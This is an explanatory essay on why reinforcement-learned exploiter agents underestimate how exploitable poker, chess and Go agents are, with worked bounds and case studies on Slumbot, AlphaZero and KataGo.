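# Why reinforcement-learned exploiters miss weaknesses in the agents they attack

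## How a trained exploiter measures weakness and how its training can fall short

An exploiter is a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. It learns by reinforcement learning, playing many games and shifting towards the choices that earned more reward, while the victim stays fixed. Researchers train exploiters to find out how badly an agent can lose to an opponent that has adapted to it. If an exploiter wins often, the victim clearly has a weakness, but if it rarely wins, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the victim is sound or the training missed a weakness.

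Ordinary match results don't show how exploitable an agent is. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out that games with hidden information often contain cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, so beating one opponent implies little about the next. For the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched agents scored 28 points apart when each faced an exploiter. Each agent faced only one exploiter run, though, so some of that gap may reflect one run going better than another.

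Researchers currently measure an agent's weakness by training an exploiter and reporting its score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds an agent fixed on one side of a game, trains an exploiter on the other side until the exploiter stops improving, and uses the exploiter's success rate as the estimate of the agent's weakness. One agent in the paper lost 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other. Rates that high are safe to believe, but a low rate from the same procedure would deserve much more suspicion because the exploiter might have missed a weakness.

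### From two players to one

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on what both players do. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the victim's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) stays fixed, the exploiter can treat the victim as part of the environment. The exploiter's situation and action then determine the probabilities of what happens next, which makes this a standard single-agent learning problem. If the victim sometimes acts at random, that randomness becomes part of the environment too.

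The policy that earns the most in this one-player problem is a best response to the victim. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore search for one, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability*. Finding a best response is easier than learning to play the whole game well, so Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, give their exploiters a tenth of the training steps that their longest-trained victims received. The search can still be difficult, however.

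### Exploitability and the lower bound

Write u(e, v) for the average winnings of exploiter e against victim v, and b for a best response to v. Write w for the value of the game, meaning what the exploiter's side earns when both sides play perfectly. The victim's exploitability is

E(v) = u(b, v) − w

A perfect victim has zero exploitability. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) defines the same quantity from the victim's perspective, as the value of the game minus the victim's payoff against the opponent that lowers that payoff the most.

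A rock-paper-scissors player might throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with one point at stake per round. The best response is to always throw paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging 0.25 points a round. Since the value of the game is zero, the player's exploitability is 0.25. An exploiter that had settled on rock would win a quarter of the rounds and lose a quarter, scoring zero on average, so its result would make the player look perfect.

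The argument in the example applies to every exploiter e. By definition, b earns the most that anyone can earn against v, so u(e, v) ≤ u(b, v). Subtracting w from both sides gives u(e, v) − w ≤ E(v). This lower bound holds however the exploiter was produced and however well it plays the game in general. Timbers, Bard and colleagues add in *Approximate Exploitability*, the 2022 conference version of the same work, that the two sides are equal only when the learned policy matches an exact best response.

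Nobody knows the value w for chess or Go, but averaging over both seats removes the need to know it. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the values for the two seats are negatives of each other, so they cancel in the average. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability in this averaged form. If the players swap seats evenly and there are no draws, perfect play on both sides gives each a 50% win rate. An exploiter that wins 90% of its games therefore proves an exploitability of at least 40 percentage points. One that wins 30% gives a lower bound of minus 20 points, which is uninformative because exploitability can never be below zero.

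A learned exploiter is unnecessary when exploitability can be calculated exactly. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that do this in under two minutes for five games with millions of distinct decision situations. But the calculation has to cover the full tree of possible play, and Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points at around 10^160 for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and 10^170 for Go. For games this large, a learned exploiter is often the only general-purpose tool.

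When an exploiter struggles, it shows that the victim is hard to learn to beat. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess agents, a strong one that a single clever line of play defeats and one that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as an agent can be, but the first is plainly the better player, and an exploiter needs more training to beat it. However, the difficulty of learning to exploit a weakness doesn't measure the weakness's size. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and about 0.25 against later versions. The later versions are probably both harder to beat and harder to learn to beat, and the drop in score doesn't separate the two effects.

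### Two gaps and some noise

Let c be the best policy that the exploiter's network and permitted actions can express, and let e be the policy that training actually delivered. What the measurement misses then splits in two:

u(b, v) − u(e, v) = [u(b, v) − u(c, v)] + [u(c, v) − u(e, v)]

Neither bracket can be negative. The difference between b and c is a representation gap, which training cannot close. A network that receives only the current position cannot choose when to play a trick based on what happened ten moves earlier, and a poker exploiter that may only bet the whole pot cannot exploit a mistake the victim makes against small bets. The difference between c and e is the optimization shortfall, which arises when the network could represent a better policy than the one training found.

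Giving an exploiter more freedom can shrink the representation gap and still make its measurement worse. Timbers and colleagues noticed this with local best response, an older poker method that estimates exploitability with a shallow search. It sometimes scored higher when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the pot or go all-in. Adding those bets leaves every fold-or-call policy available, so the best expressible policy cannot have become worse, and the lower scores came from the search.

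The two gaps are hard to tell apart because researchers rarely know c. In Leduc poker, a game small enough to solve exactly, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against a victim that moved at random. The exploiter reached 99.6% of the exact value with a table holding a separate entry for each situation, and 85.9% with a neural network. A table can express any policy in a game this small, so representation cannot explain the table's small deficit. The network's 14% deficit could come from either gap. One clean test is to train the same network, with the same permitted actions, by a different method. If the new run truly earns more, at least that difference was optimization shortfall in the old one.

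Researchers estimate u(e, v) from a finite number of games. For a win rate q over n games, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). At q = 0.5 and n = 1,000 that is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 3 points either way, the same margin that *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports for 1,000 games. Because this noise can raise the estimate as well as lower it, the lower bound holds strictly for the exploiter's true average but only approximately for the measured one. Picking the highest score from several runs also favours lucky runs, a bias that researchers can remove by testing the chosen exploiter on fresh games.

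### Why losing teaches so little

Many exploiters learn by a policy-gradient method. The network assigns a probability to each available action, and the exploiter plays a batch of games by choosing according to those probabilities. Training then compares how each game went with how games went on average. Actions from better-than-average games become a little more probable and actions from worse-than-average games a little less. In symbols, the weights move in the direction given by the average, over all the actions played, of

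A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest, and the advantage, A, is how much better than average the outcome was.

Suppose the exploiter loses every game in the batch and each loss scores −1. The average is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the formula gives no direction for improvement. Leaving out the comparison with the average does not help. Training would then try to lower the probability of every sampled action equally, but because the probabilities must add up to one, these changes cancel on average and leave only random drift. If only the final result is rewarded, training treats a game in which the exploiter came within one move of winning the same as one in which it blundered immediately.

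An exploiter with chance p of winning a single game has a (1 − p)^N chance of winning none of N games. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language models in *I-SDPO*. They calculate that a model with a 10% success rate fails all 16 attempts at a problem about 18.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% at a 20% success rate. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems where success is so rare that a batch of attempts gives essentially no signal.

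An exploiter facing a strong victim can start out winning almost no games. If its probability of winning each game is p = 0.0001, it has about a 37% chance of winning none of 10,000 games, and it needs roughly 30,000 games for a 95% chance of at least one win. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when successes are rare, the learning signal is noisy because it comes from very few samples. A winning game will also contain many moves that had nothing to do with the win, and training makes those moves more probable too.

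Exploits that need a sequence of moves are harder to find. Suppose an exploit takes ten particular moves, and the untrained exploiter tries each of them one time in twenty. It will play all ten about once in 20^10 (roughly 10^13) games, which would take some 28,000 years at a million games a day. If something could first raise the probability of each move to one half, the exploit would occur about once in a thousand games, and ordinary training could then reinforce it. A reward for the final result alone cannot raise those probabilities, because the exploiter gets the same reward for nine correct moves as for none.

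A better estimate of the gradient would not solve the problem, because the exact gradient can be almost zero even for a bad policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where only one of four actions leads onward. If the agent picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, and the chain is long enough, the exact gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000 that is below 10^−119, although the policy is far from optimal. A policy that never reaches any reward has a gradient of exactly zero. An exploiter's learning curve can therefore be flat either because it has found the best response or because it has found nothing.

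The same work limits the result to methods that follow the gradient. Algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain in a reasonable number of steps. The difficulty therefore comes from combining a particular learning method with a particular reward, and changing either one can help.

### Tree search and self-play

The strongest chess and Go agents combine a neural network with tree search. Before each move, the agent builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The search uses the network's move probabilities and its estimate of who will win to focus on promising lines. The number of positions examined is called the number of visits, and more visits generally mean stronger play. An agent can also play without search, choosing moves directly from the network's probabilities.

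Such agents usually learn by self-play, meaning they play games against themselves. The network learns to imitate the moves that its own search preferred and to predict the winner. Self-play removes many weaknesses, because an agent that keeps losing to one of its own tricks will learn to counter it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the exploits that are easy to discover are mostly gone before anyone attacks the agent. The weaknesses that remain in a well-trained victim are likely to be ones that rarely come up in play, and an exploiter's training tends to miss these too.

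An exploiter can also use tree search. Wang and colleagues trained theirs by playing it against the frozen victim and having it learn only from its own turns. During search, the exploiter uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Running the victim's full search for each reply would give better predictions, but it would multiply the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search.

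Search does not help an exploiter that always loses, because its network learns to predict a loss from every position, which leaves the search little basis for choosing one line over another. Timbers and colleagues believe this is why the exploiter they trained against a chess agent never won. Wang and colleagues' exploiter started from random weights and at first lost almost every game to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It was partly protected because it used KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict such things as the opponent's next move and who will own each point of the board, which it can learn as well from a lost game as from a won one.

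### Five failures and what helps

Sparse wins, the failure described above, have two common remedies. One is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult victims. The exploiter moves to the next victim once it beats the current one often enough. The easier victims can be early saved versions of the final one, or the final one with fewer visits. Each stage gives the next a warm start, so training begins from an already trained network instead of random weights. The other remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress before the exploiter can win. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their exploiters only at the end of each game and scored a tie as a loss, while their victims had learned with extra rewards early in training. Both remedies influence what the exploiter learns. A curriculum favours weaknesses that the easier victims share with the final one, and a shaped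 reward can lead the exploiter to collect intermediate rewards instead of winning.

An exploiter that already wins a fair number of games may also never reach the positions where the victim plays worst. Random variation in its moves mostly produces games similar to those it already plays. An exploration bonus rewards the exploiter for reaching states or trying behaviours it has rarely tried before. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, warn that a badly scaled bonus can outweigh the real reward, so that the agent fails to detect that it has completed the task.

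A limited network causes a representation gap, and the fix is a larger network, a memory of earlier moves or a longer list of permitted actions. Each of these enlarges the space of policies and can make training harder, as the poker search with more betting options suggests.

An exploiter can also stop improving once it finds a trick that works. If the trick wins 60% of its games, most small changes to it win less often, so training reverses them. The exploiter has reached a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. Wang and colleagues found a second, very different exploit of KataGo only after they had blocked the first. Restarting training from a new random seed or starting network takes less work and may lead to a different policy. Every run gives a valid lower bound on the agent's weakness, so researchers can keep the highest, as Holeček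 and Lisý do over ten runs.

Randomness in the victim's play makes its weaknesses harder to find and measure. If the victim errs only some of the time, a good line of attack often loses, and the exploiter needs many more games to tell it from a bad one. An exploit that depends on several errors in a row works less often with each error it requires. Random play can also make the victim less exploitable, because an opponent cannot reliably punish mistakes it cannot predict. A lower score against a randomizing victim may therefore reflect lower exploitability, a larger optimization shortfall, or both. Training for more games against the same victim can reduce the shortfall but does not change the victim's exploitability.

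## Poker agents whose true weakness is known

In poker, researchers can calculate exactly how exploitable a victim is when the game is tiny or the victim follows a trivial rule, such as calling every bet. Dividing an exploiter's winnings by that figure gives the share of the weakness that it found.

### Tables and networks in small games

Leduc poker uses a deck of six cards. Each player holds one private card, one shared card appears between the two betting rounds, and all raises have a fixed size. The game has fewer than a thousand distinct decision situations. In the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, the exploiters combined tree search with a learned guide, which was a table in some runs and a neural network in others. Before each decision, the search repeatedly drew a possible private card for the victim, using the probabilities implied by the victim's policy and its actions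 so far. For each draw, it simulated a continuation of the game, and it averaged the results for each action.

A best response wins 4.74 chips from the random Leduc victim over two hands, one in each seat. The table recovered 99.6% of this and the network 85.9%. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the table recovered 97.4% and the network 94.2%. Replacing the table with a network lowered the share recovered by about 14 percentage points in Leduc and 3 in Liar's Dice.

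Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the Leduc result. The network had eight layers of 128 units, or more than 100,000 weights, so it should have had room to memorize an answer for every situation in the game. Timbers and colleagues also found that changing the architecture made little difference, while changing the number of simulated continuations made a large one. But a network can do worse than a table even when it has enough capacity. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, whereas a network's answers all share the same weights, so an update after a hand with a king also changes what the network predicts for a queen and can spoil an answer that was already correct.

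The same type of network recovered 93.3% against another Leduc victim, trained by a policy-gradient method over 100,000 games. That victim was almost as exploitable as the random one, conceding 4.78 chips to a best response compared with 4.74. It probably played more predictably, which would have given the exploiter fewer situations to learn and less noisy results in each. However, the two victims have different best responses, and one may be easier for a network to represent. A more direct test would be to compute the exact best response to the random victim, train the network to copy it, and measure how much the copy wins. If the copy won nearly 4.74 chips, almost all of the missing 14% would be optimization shortfall.

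The 2022 conference version added victims that play much more sensibly. They were trained with ten iterations of CFR+, an algorithm that approaches perfect play by repeatedly correcting its past decisions. In small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, the exploiters recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the victims' true exploitability. Timbers and colleagues warn that these percentages become unstable as exploitability approaches zero, because even a small absolute error is then a large share of it.

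They also compared two Leduc victims with nearly identical exploitability, one that always folds (1.00) and one from seven iterations of CFR+ (1.01). The exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ victim. An evaluation with a small training budget could therefore have rated that victim as safer, although a best response wins almost the same amount from both.

The representation gap from missing information can be large. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained one network against a pool of poker opponents and gave it a record of the hands it had already played against the current opponent. In Leduc poker, the network won about one big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand from weak opponents. Hiding the record cut its winnings by roughly half. Without the record, the network cannot distinguish an opponent who bluffs too much from one who folds too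 much, so it has to compromise. The drop may overstate the record's value, since this network had learned to rely on it. An exploiter with a single fixed victim does not need to identify its opponent, so the lack of such a record cannot explain the 14% deficit in Leduc.

### Victims that never fold

In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones over four betting rounds. The limit form of the game fixes the bet sizes, which keeps it just small enough for researchers to compute exact best responses. A victim that always calls loses 2.33 big blinds to a best response, again counting one hand in each seat. The exploiter from 2020 won 1.61, or 69%. Against a random victim, the same method recovered 98.9%. (The 2020 text calls this game no-limit in one place and limit in another, but the true values only fit limit hold'em.)

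Noise probably explains the missing 31%. Sparse rewards cannot, because a victim that calls with any cards loses about half its hands to anyone who stays in, so the exploiter wins often from the start. Bluffing never works against this victim, and the only way to profit is to put in more money when holding the better cards. Luck decides most single hands, so an exploiter needs many of them to learn that raising with a slightly better hand pays. A random victim's mistakes are easier to notice because they lose much more, 8.80 big blinds in total.

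By 2022, the exploiter was winning 2,270 of the possible 2,330 thousandths of a big blind from the victim that always calls, or about 97%. The victim and the game had not changed, so the improvement came from the exploiter. The discussion of the poker results doesn't explain the improvement, which could have come from better training, more search or a larger network. A researcher who had taken the 2020 score as the victim's exploitability would have underestimated it by almost a third.

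No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to their whole stack, which is 200 big blinds in the standard research version. The game is too large for exact calculation in general, but the best response to always calling is simple. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe it as waiting until all the shared cards are out and then betting everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the exploiter wins three quarters of those bets. Its average winnings per hand are therefore

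½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds

The learned exploiter from 2022 won 49.7. It also won 47.9 from a victim that calls half the time and raises otherwise.

Against a victim that always raises, the exploiter recovered only 77%, but this percentage probably understates how well it did. Timbers and colleagues used 50 big blinds as the true value for this victim too, and they point out that 50 is only an upper bound here. They seem to be right, because the victim's raises force the exploiter to put in more chips or fold before all the cards are out, whereas a victim that always calls lets it wait almost for free. If the true value were 40, for example, the exploiter's winnings of about 38.5 would be a recovery of 96%.

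The bound depends on the victim never folding, because an exploiter can win a pot with the worse hand if the victim folds. Lisý and Bowling won 80.7 big blinds per hand from a victim that acted at random and so folded to an all-in bet half the time.

### How local best response chooses a bet

Lisý and Bowling designed local best response, the shallow search mentioned earlier, by hand for poker. It involves no training, but it needs access to the victim's policy. It works as follows:

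1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of private cards that the victim could hold.
2. After each action by the victim, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would act that way with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. Go through every way the remaining shared cards could fall, and find the chance p of winning if nobody bets again.
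4. Score folding as zero. Score calling as pP − (1 − p)c, where P is the pot and c is the cost of the call.
5. For each possible bet a, find the chance f that the victim folds at once and the chance p′ of beating the hands with which it would continue. Score the bet as fP + (1 − f)[p′(P + a) − (1 − p′)(c + a)].
6. Take the action with the highest score, or fold if no score is above zero.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the exploiter has a 60% chance of winning. Checking (declining to bet) scores 6. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold 60% of the time, and the exploiter wins 40% of the hands in which the victim calls, the bet scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6.8. Local best response therefore bets. The scores assume that both players only check or call afterwards, so they leave out any gain from checking now and betting later with more information.

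When local best response could bet in every round, this omission limited it to 34.0 of the possible 50 big blinds against the victim that always calls. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. With a 51% chance before any shared cards appear, going all-in earns (0.51 − 0.49) × 200 = 4 big blinds on average. Waiting loses almost nothing against a caller and lets the exploiter bet only if the final cards are good. The search won 49.0 when Lisý and Bowling forced it to call in the first two rounds, a rule that helped only by preventing bad early bets.

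One of the attacked programs distinguished every possible hand but had planned only for folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. An exact best response using only those four actions wins 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. Local best response, using the same four actions, lost 536 thousandths per hand, which is 626 worse than the exact best response. Nobody could have told from that score alone that the program had any weakness.

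The program treated any unfamiliar bet as a similar one it had planned for. When Lisý and Bowling let the search choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the search won 2,403. An exploiter limited to the original four actions therefore has a representation gap of at least 2,403 − 90 = 2,313 thousandths, however well it searches. The two gaps can be separated here only because the 90 comes from an exact calculation.

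### The Slumbot comparison

Slumbot is a strong no-limit program by Eric Jackson. He computed its strategy in advance by solving a simplified game, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. It came second in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, losing to the winner by only about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand. *OpenHoldem* (2020) tested four other programs against the version on Slumbot's website, and the best won 111 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Exploiters have won far more, as the table shows in the same unit.

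| Exploiter | Permitted actions | First two rounds | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Fold, call | Unrestricted | 522 |
| Local best response | Fold, call | Check or call only | 496 |
| Local best response | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Unrestricted | 763 |
| Local best response | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Check or call only | 3,763 |
| Local best response | Fold, call, pot, all-in | Check or call only | 4,020 |
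| Learned exploiter | Fold, call, pot, all-in | Unrestricted | 1,259 |

Forcing local best response to wait raised its winnings about fivefold when it had 56 bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling explain that it otherwise bets too much before it has learned enough about the victim's cards, or makes the victim fold while the pot is still small. Consistent with this explanation, forcing it to wait made no clear difference when it could only fold or call, and so had no early bets to mistime (522 against 496, each with a margin of about 50).

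The learned exploiter beat both unrestricted searches but did much worse than the two restricted searches that could bet. It could use the same four actions as the search that won 4,020, and it was free to check or call for two rounds. A best response using those actions must therefore win at least about 4,020 from Slumbot. If both exploiters faced the same victim, the learned one won at most 31% of what its permitted actions allowed, and its estimate was too low by at least 2,761 thousandths.

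However, Lisý and Bowling tested the original Slumbot, while Timbers and colleagues tested a best-effort reproduction that used Jackson's data files, newer code and the configuration he believed was the closest match. The reproduction may be harder to exploit, so the 31% is only approximate. This difference probably doesn't account for most of the gap. With the same four actions and the same forced waiting, local best response won between 2,597 and 4,040 from each of the four competition programs it faced. For 1,259 to be close to the truth, the reproduction would have to be less than half as exploitable as the toughest of those programs. Running local best response on the reproduction would directly test how much the difference matters.

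The learned exploiter's low score could come from poor optimization or a limited network, but not from a shortage of permitted actions. The evidence leans towards poor optimization. The exploiter won 49.7 big blinds from the no-limit victim that always calls, without being forced to wait, so its network and search could represent a patient strategy against at least one victim. Wang and colleagues' exploiter also beat KataGo with a much smaller network than KataGo's own.

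Patience is probably harder to learn against Slumbot. Early bets win some small pots immediately, while checking is profitable only if the exploiter has already learned to profit in the later rounds. An exploiter that has learned to bet early may therefore lose money at first when it checks more often, and training would push it back, making early betting a local optimum. Researchers could test this by training the same network to copy the restricted local best response. If the copy won much more than 1,259, the network was large enough to do better, and further training could start from the copy.

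## AlphaZero agents in chess and Go, and exploiters that never win

An untrained poker exploiter still wins some hands because it sometimes gets lucky cards. Chess and Go have no element of chance, so an untrained exploiter can lose every game to a strong victim.

This seems to have happened in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero method combines self-play with tree search. In the 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues used AlphaZero to train a chess agent and trained exploiters against copies of it saved during training. The exploiter learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training batches, where a batch is the group of positions used for one update to the weights. It did not beat any copy saved after 100,000 batches or more. Three repeat runs gave the same result.

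Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never got a first win against the later copies and therefore had no learning signal. The formula in Timbers and colleagues' 2022 version makes it possible to follow this step by step. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the result that the network predicted, p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. The first term improves the prediction of the result, and the second makes the network imitate its own search.

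If the exploiter loses every game, z is always −1, and the network soon predicts −1 for every position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of their work on KataGo, give the usual rule for where the search goes next. On the exploiter's turn, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + α p(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average predicted result after move a, N(a) is the number of visits the move has had, N is the total for all moves, and α is a constant. When every Q(a) equals −1, only the second part can separate the moves, and the visits end up almost proportional to p(a). With two moves at 70% and 30%, a search of 800 visits gives them about 560 and 240. The search has returned the probabilities it started from, so the network has nothing to learn from it. Random noise in the search can shift these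 numbers, but not towards better moves.

A checkmate inside the search tree would break the tie, because the search scores finished games by their real result. But the exploiter must first reach a position where mate is a few moves away, and a strong victim rarely allows one. Draws could also help, because they score 0 and an exploiter that sometimes drew would learn to prefer those games to losses. The explanation therefore holds only if the exploiter lost almost every game, which is a stronger condition than never winning.

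As a fix, Timbers and colleagues proposed pre-training the exploiter on games between the agents. Those games contain wins, so the network would learn which positions lead to them before it faced the victim. The drawback is that the exploiter would probably begin by playing like its victim. Wang and colleagues argue that starting from random weights encourages an exploiter to look for weaknesses, whereas starting from a trained network may simply produce a stronger player. But pre-training evidently doesn't rule out finding an exploit, because they also started one exploiter from an early saved version of KataGo, and it found a real flaw in a victim whose rules for passing they had changed.

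### Did the later chess victims have fewer weaknesses?

The later copies had trained for longer, so self-play may have removed the mistakes that the first exploiter used. The repeat runs do little to settle this, because every run would fail whether the later victims had no weakness or each run started with almost no chance of a win. Even a method with a 30% chance of success per run would fail three times in a row about 34% of the time.

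But the copy from 100,000 batches very likely had some weakness. AlphaZero agents normally keep improving with training, so a later copy would probably win games against it. That later copy is itself a possible exploiter, and a network of the same type can represent it. Wang and colleagues also noted in 2022 that the fully trained chess agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Stockfish at its strongest setting would therefore very likely win games against the agent, which would prove that winning policies exist even against the last copy.

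A weaker version of the objection is more plausible. Self-play may have made the victim's mistakes rarer without removing them, so that a best response would still win, only less often. This fits the lack-of-signal explanation, because rarer mistakes also delay the first win. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength in chess, each 400 points cuts the weaker player's odds by a factor of ten. If the victim gains 1,200 points, an exploiter's chance of a first win falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The exploiter's score could therefore drop abruptly between two copies of the victim even if the victim had improved steadily.

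The abrupt change from beating one copy to never beating the next fits this account, but the two copies were 50,000 batches apart. If exploiters had also been trained against copies from 60,000, 70,000 and 80,000 batches, the win rate might have fallen gradually from copy to copy, which would point more towards shrinking weaknesses.

The training records could distinguish between these explanations more directly. If the exploiter lost almost every game and predicted a loss from every position, it had no signal to learn from. If it won a few hundred games and still didn't improve, there was another cause, perhaps that the training budget was too small or that the victim's mistakes could rarely be repeated.

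Another test would be to train the exploiter's network to copy a stronger player that sometimes beats the victim, so that it starts with some wins, and then continue with ordinary exploiter training. If its win rate rose well above the stronger player's, that would show that the victim had a larger weakness and that the original exploiter had lacked a way to start learning about it. A level win rate would be harder to interpret, because the copied style of play could itself be a local optimum.

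On the available evidence, the chess exploiter's result of zero almost certainly understates how exploitable its victims were, most likely because the exploiter never got a first win to learn from. It is still unknown how exploitable the later victims were.

### Two Go agents at full strength

The 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability* drops the chess agents and reports attacks on two AlphaZero agents that play Go. The agents differ in how their networks learned to predict the winner. AlphaZero MSE learned from the final result of each game, which is the standard method, while AlphaZero TD25 learned from its own prediction 25 steps later in the game. TD25 is the stronger player. MSE won only 23.25% of the games between them, a difference of 207 Elo points.

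Both agents used 800 simulations (Timbers and colleagues' term for visits) per move. The exploiter trained for 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each. According to Wang and colleagues, who asked the Timbers team, the victims had trained for eight times as many steps, the full 800,000 of the original AlphaZero. The exploiter's runs still used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips just to play the games.

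Nobody has tested these victims against human players. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an AlphaZero agent at 800 visits by comparing it with people indirectly, through chains of other programs. A chain through Pachi, an open-source Go program, gives a rating of 3,813, when the world's top player was rated 3,845. Another, through early versions of AlphaGo, places the agent slightly above the former champion Lee Sedol. Even the lowest estimate, 3,174 from a chain through the weaker program GnuGo, places it roughly among the top 300 players. These estimates are reliable only if differences in strength add up from one program to the next, which is doubtful over gaps this large.

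Without a curriculum, the exploiter eventually won about 20% of its games against MSE and 40% against TD25. Timbers and colleagues concluded that MSE was less exploitable, even though it was the weaker player in games between the two.

These scores alone cannot support the ranking. The usual half-point in Go scoring rules out draws, so with an even split of colours, win rates of 20% and 40% give lower bounds of minus 30 and minus 10 percentage points. Both bounds are negative, so neither run proves any weakness.

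In Go, the exploiter won some games from a random start against victims at full search. So not every strong victim causes the total lack of wins that Timbers and colleagues blamed for the exploiter's failure in chess. It is unclear why Go was easier to start learning.

### Raising the victim's search in steps

Timbers and colleagues built a curriculum of easier victims by reducing AlphaZero's search. They first trained the exploiter against AlphaZero with one visit per move. They then trained the resulting network against AlphaZero with 10 visits, and continued in the same way through 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%.

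Wang and colleagues describe the same learning curves differently, giving the exploiter a win rate of 90% against the victim without search and 65% against the victim with 800 visits. The two accounts agree if the win rate was about 90% at the start of the curriculum and fell as the victim searched more. For the full-strength victim, 65% is the safer figure because it was reported for a stated number of visits. The table shows the lower bound each win rate would imply, in percentage points, assuming an even split of colours.

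| Victim at 800 visits | Exploiter's training | Win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero MSE | Direct | About 20% | −30 |
| AlphaZero TD25 | Direct | About 40% | −10 |
| AlphaZero, as read by Wang and colleagues | Curriculum | 65% | 15 |
| AlphaZero, as summarised by Timbers and colleagues | Curriculum | Around 90% | 40 |

Either figure changes the estimate from no proven weakness to a clear weakness. Even if 65% is right and refers to TD25, the direct run fell at least 25 points short of what the exploiter could achieve. If the 65% refers to MSE, the shortfall was at least 45 points. The exploiter had the same permitted moves in both cases, and presumably the same type of network, so the difference is almost entirely optimization shortfall.

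This also undermines the ranking of the two variants. They were 20 points apart in the direct runs, which is less than the smallest error that the curriculum revealed. In discussing the curriculum, Timbers and colleagues give one overall figure and don't rank the variants again. If both ended near 90%, little of the original difference remained. MSE may still be the safer agent, but the direct runs are poor evidence for it. Timbers and colleagues averaged the last five network updates, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't show how much a second run would have differed.

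Some of the improvement may have come from extra training. If each of the seven stages had its own 100,000 steps, the curriculum exploiter trained seven times as long as the direct one. Training the direct exploiter for the same total number of steps would show how much the order of the victims mattered. Extra training alone would not help an exploiter with no learning signal, but the direct Go exploiter was already winning games, so it might have kept improving.

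For the same reason, the Go result only indirectly supports the explanation of the chess failure. It shows that an exploiter can score far lower than it could against a strong AlphaZero agent, and that training against weaker versions of the victim can close much of the gap, but it doesn't show an exploiter going from no wins to many. Running the search curriculum against the later chess victims would test that, because the exploiter would have learned something about how to win before it faced the 800-visit victim.

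### Why less search supplies early wins

With one visit, an AlphaZero agent usually plays the move its network ranks highest, even if that move is bad. With more visits, the agent also searches the replies to that move, and if the network rates the positions a few moves later as bad, the search shifts to other moves. Reducing the number of visits therefore exposes mistakes that a short search would have corrected.

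Wang and colleagues wrote a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win the game. It won every game against an older saved version of KataGo that played without search. KataGo was much harder to beat this way when it had at least four visits per move. An untrained exploiter would be worse than the random program at choosing when to pass, but it would still win some games by chance against the version without search.

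Starting against a victim that searches little has a second advantage, because the exploiter can learn while its own search still predicts the victim's replies accurately. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter, like the one trained against KataGo, predicted these replies from the victim's network alone. When the victim uses one visit, the predictions are close to what it will do. At 800 visits, the victim often finds a better reply than its network first suggested, and the exploiter's plan fails.

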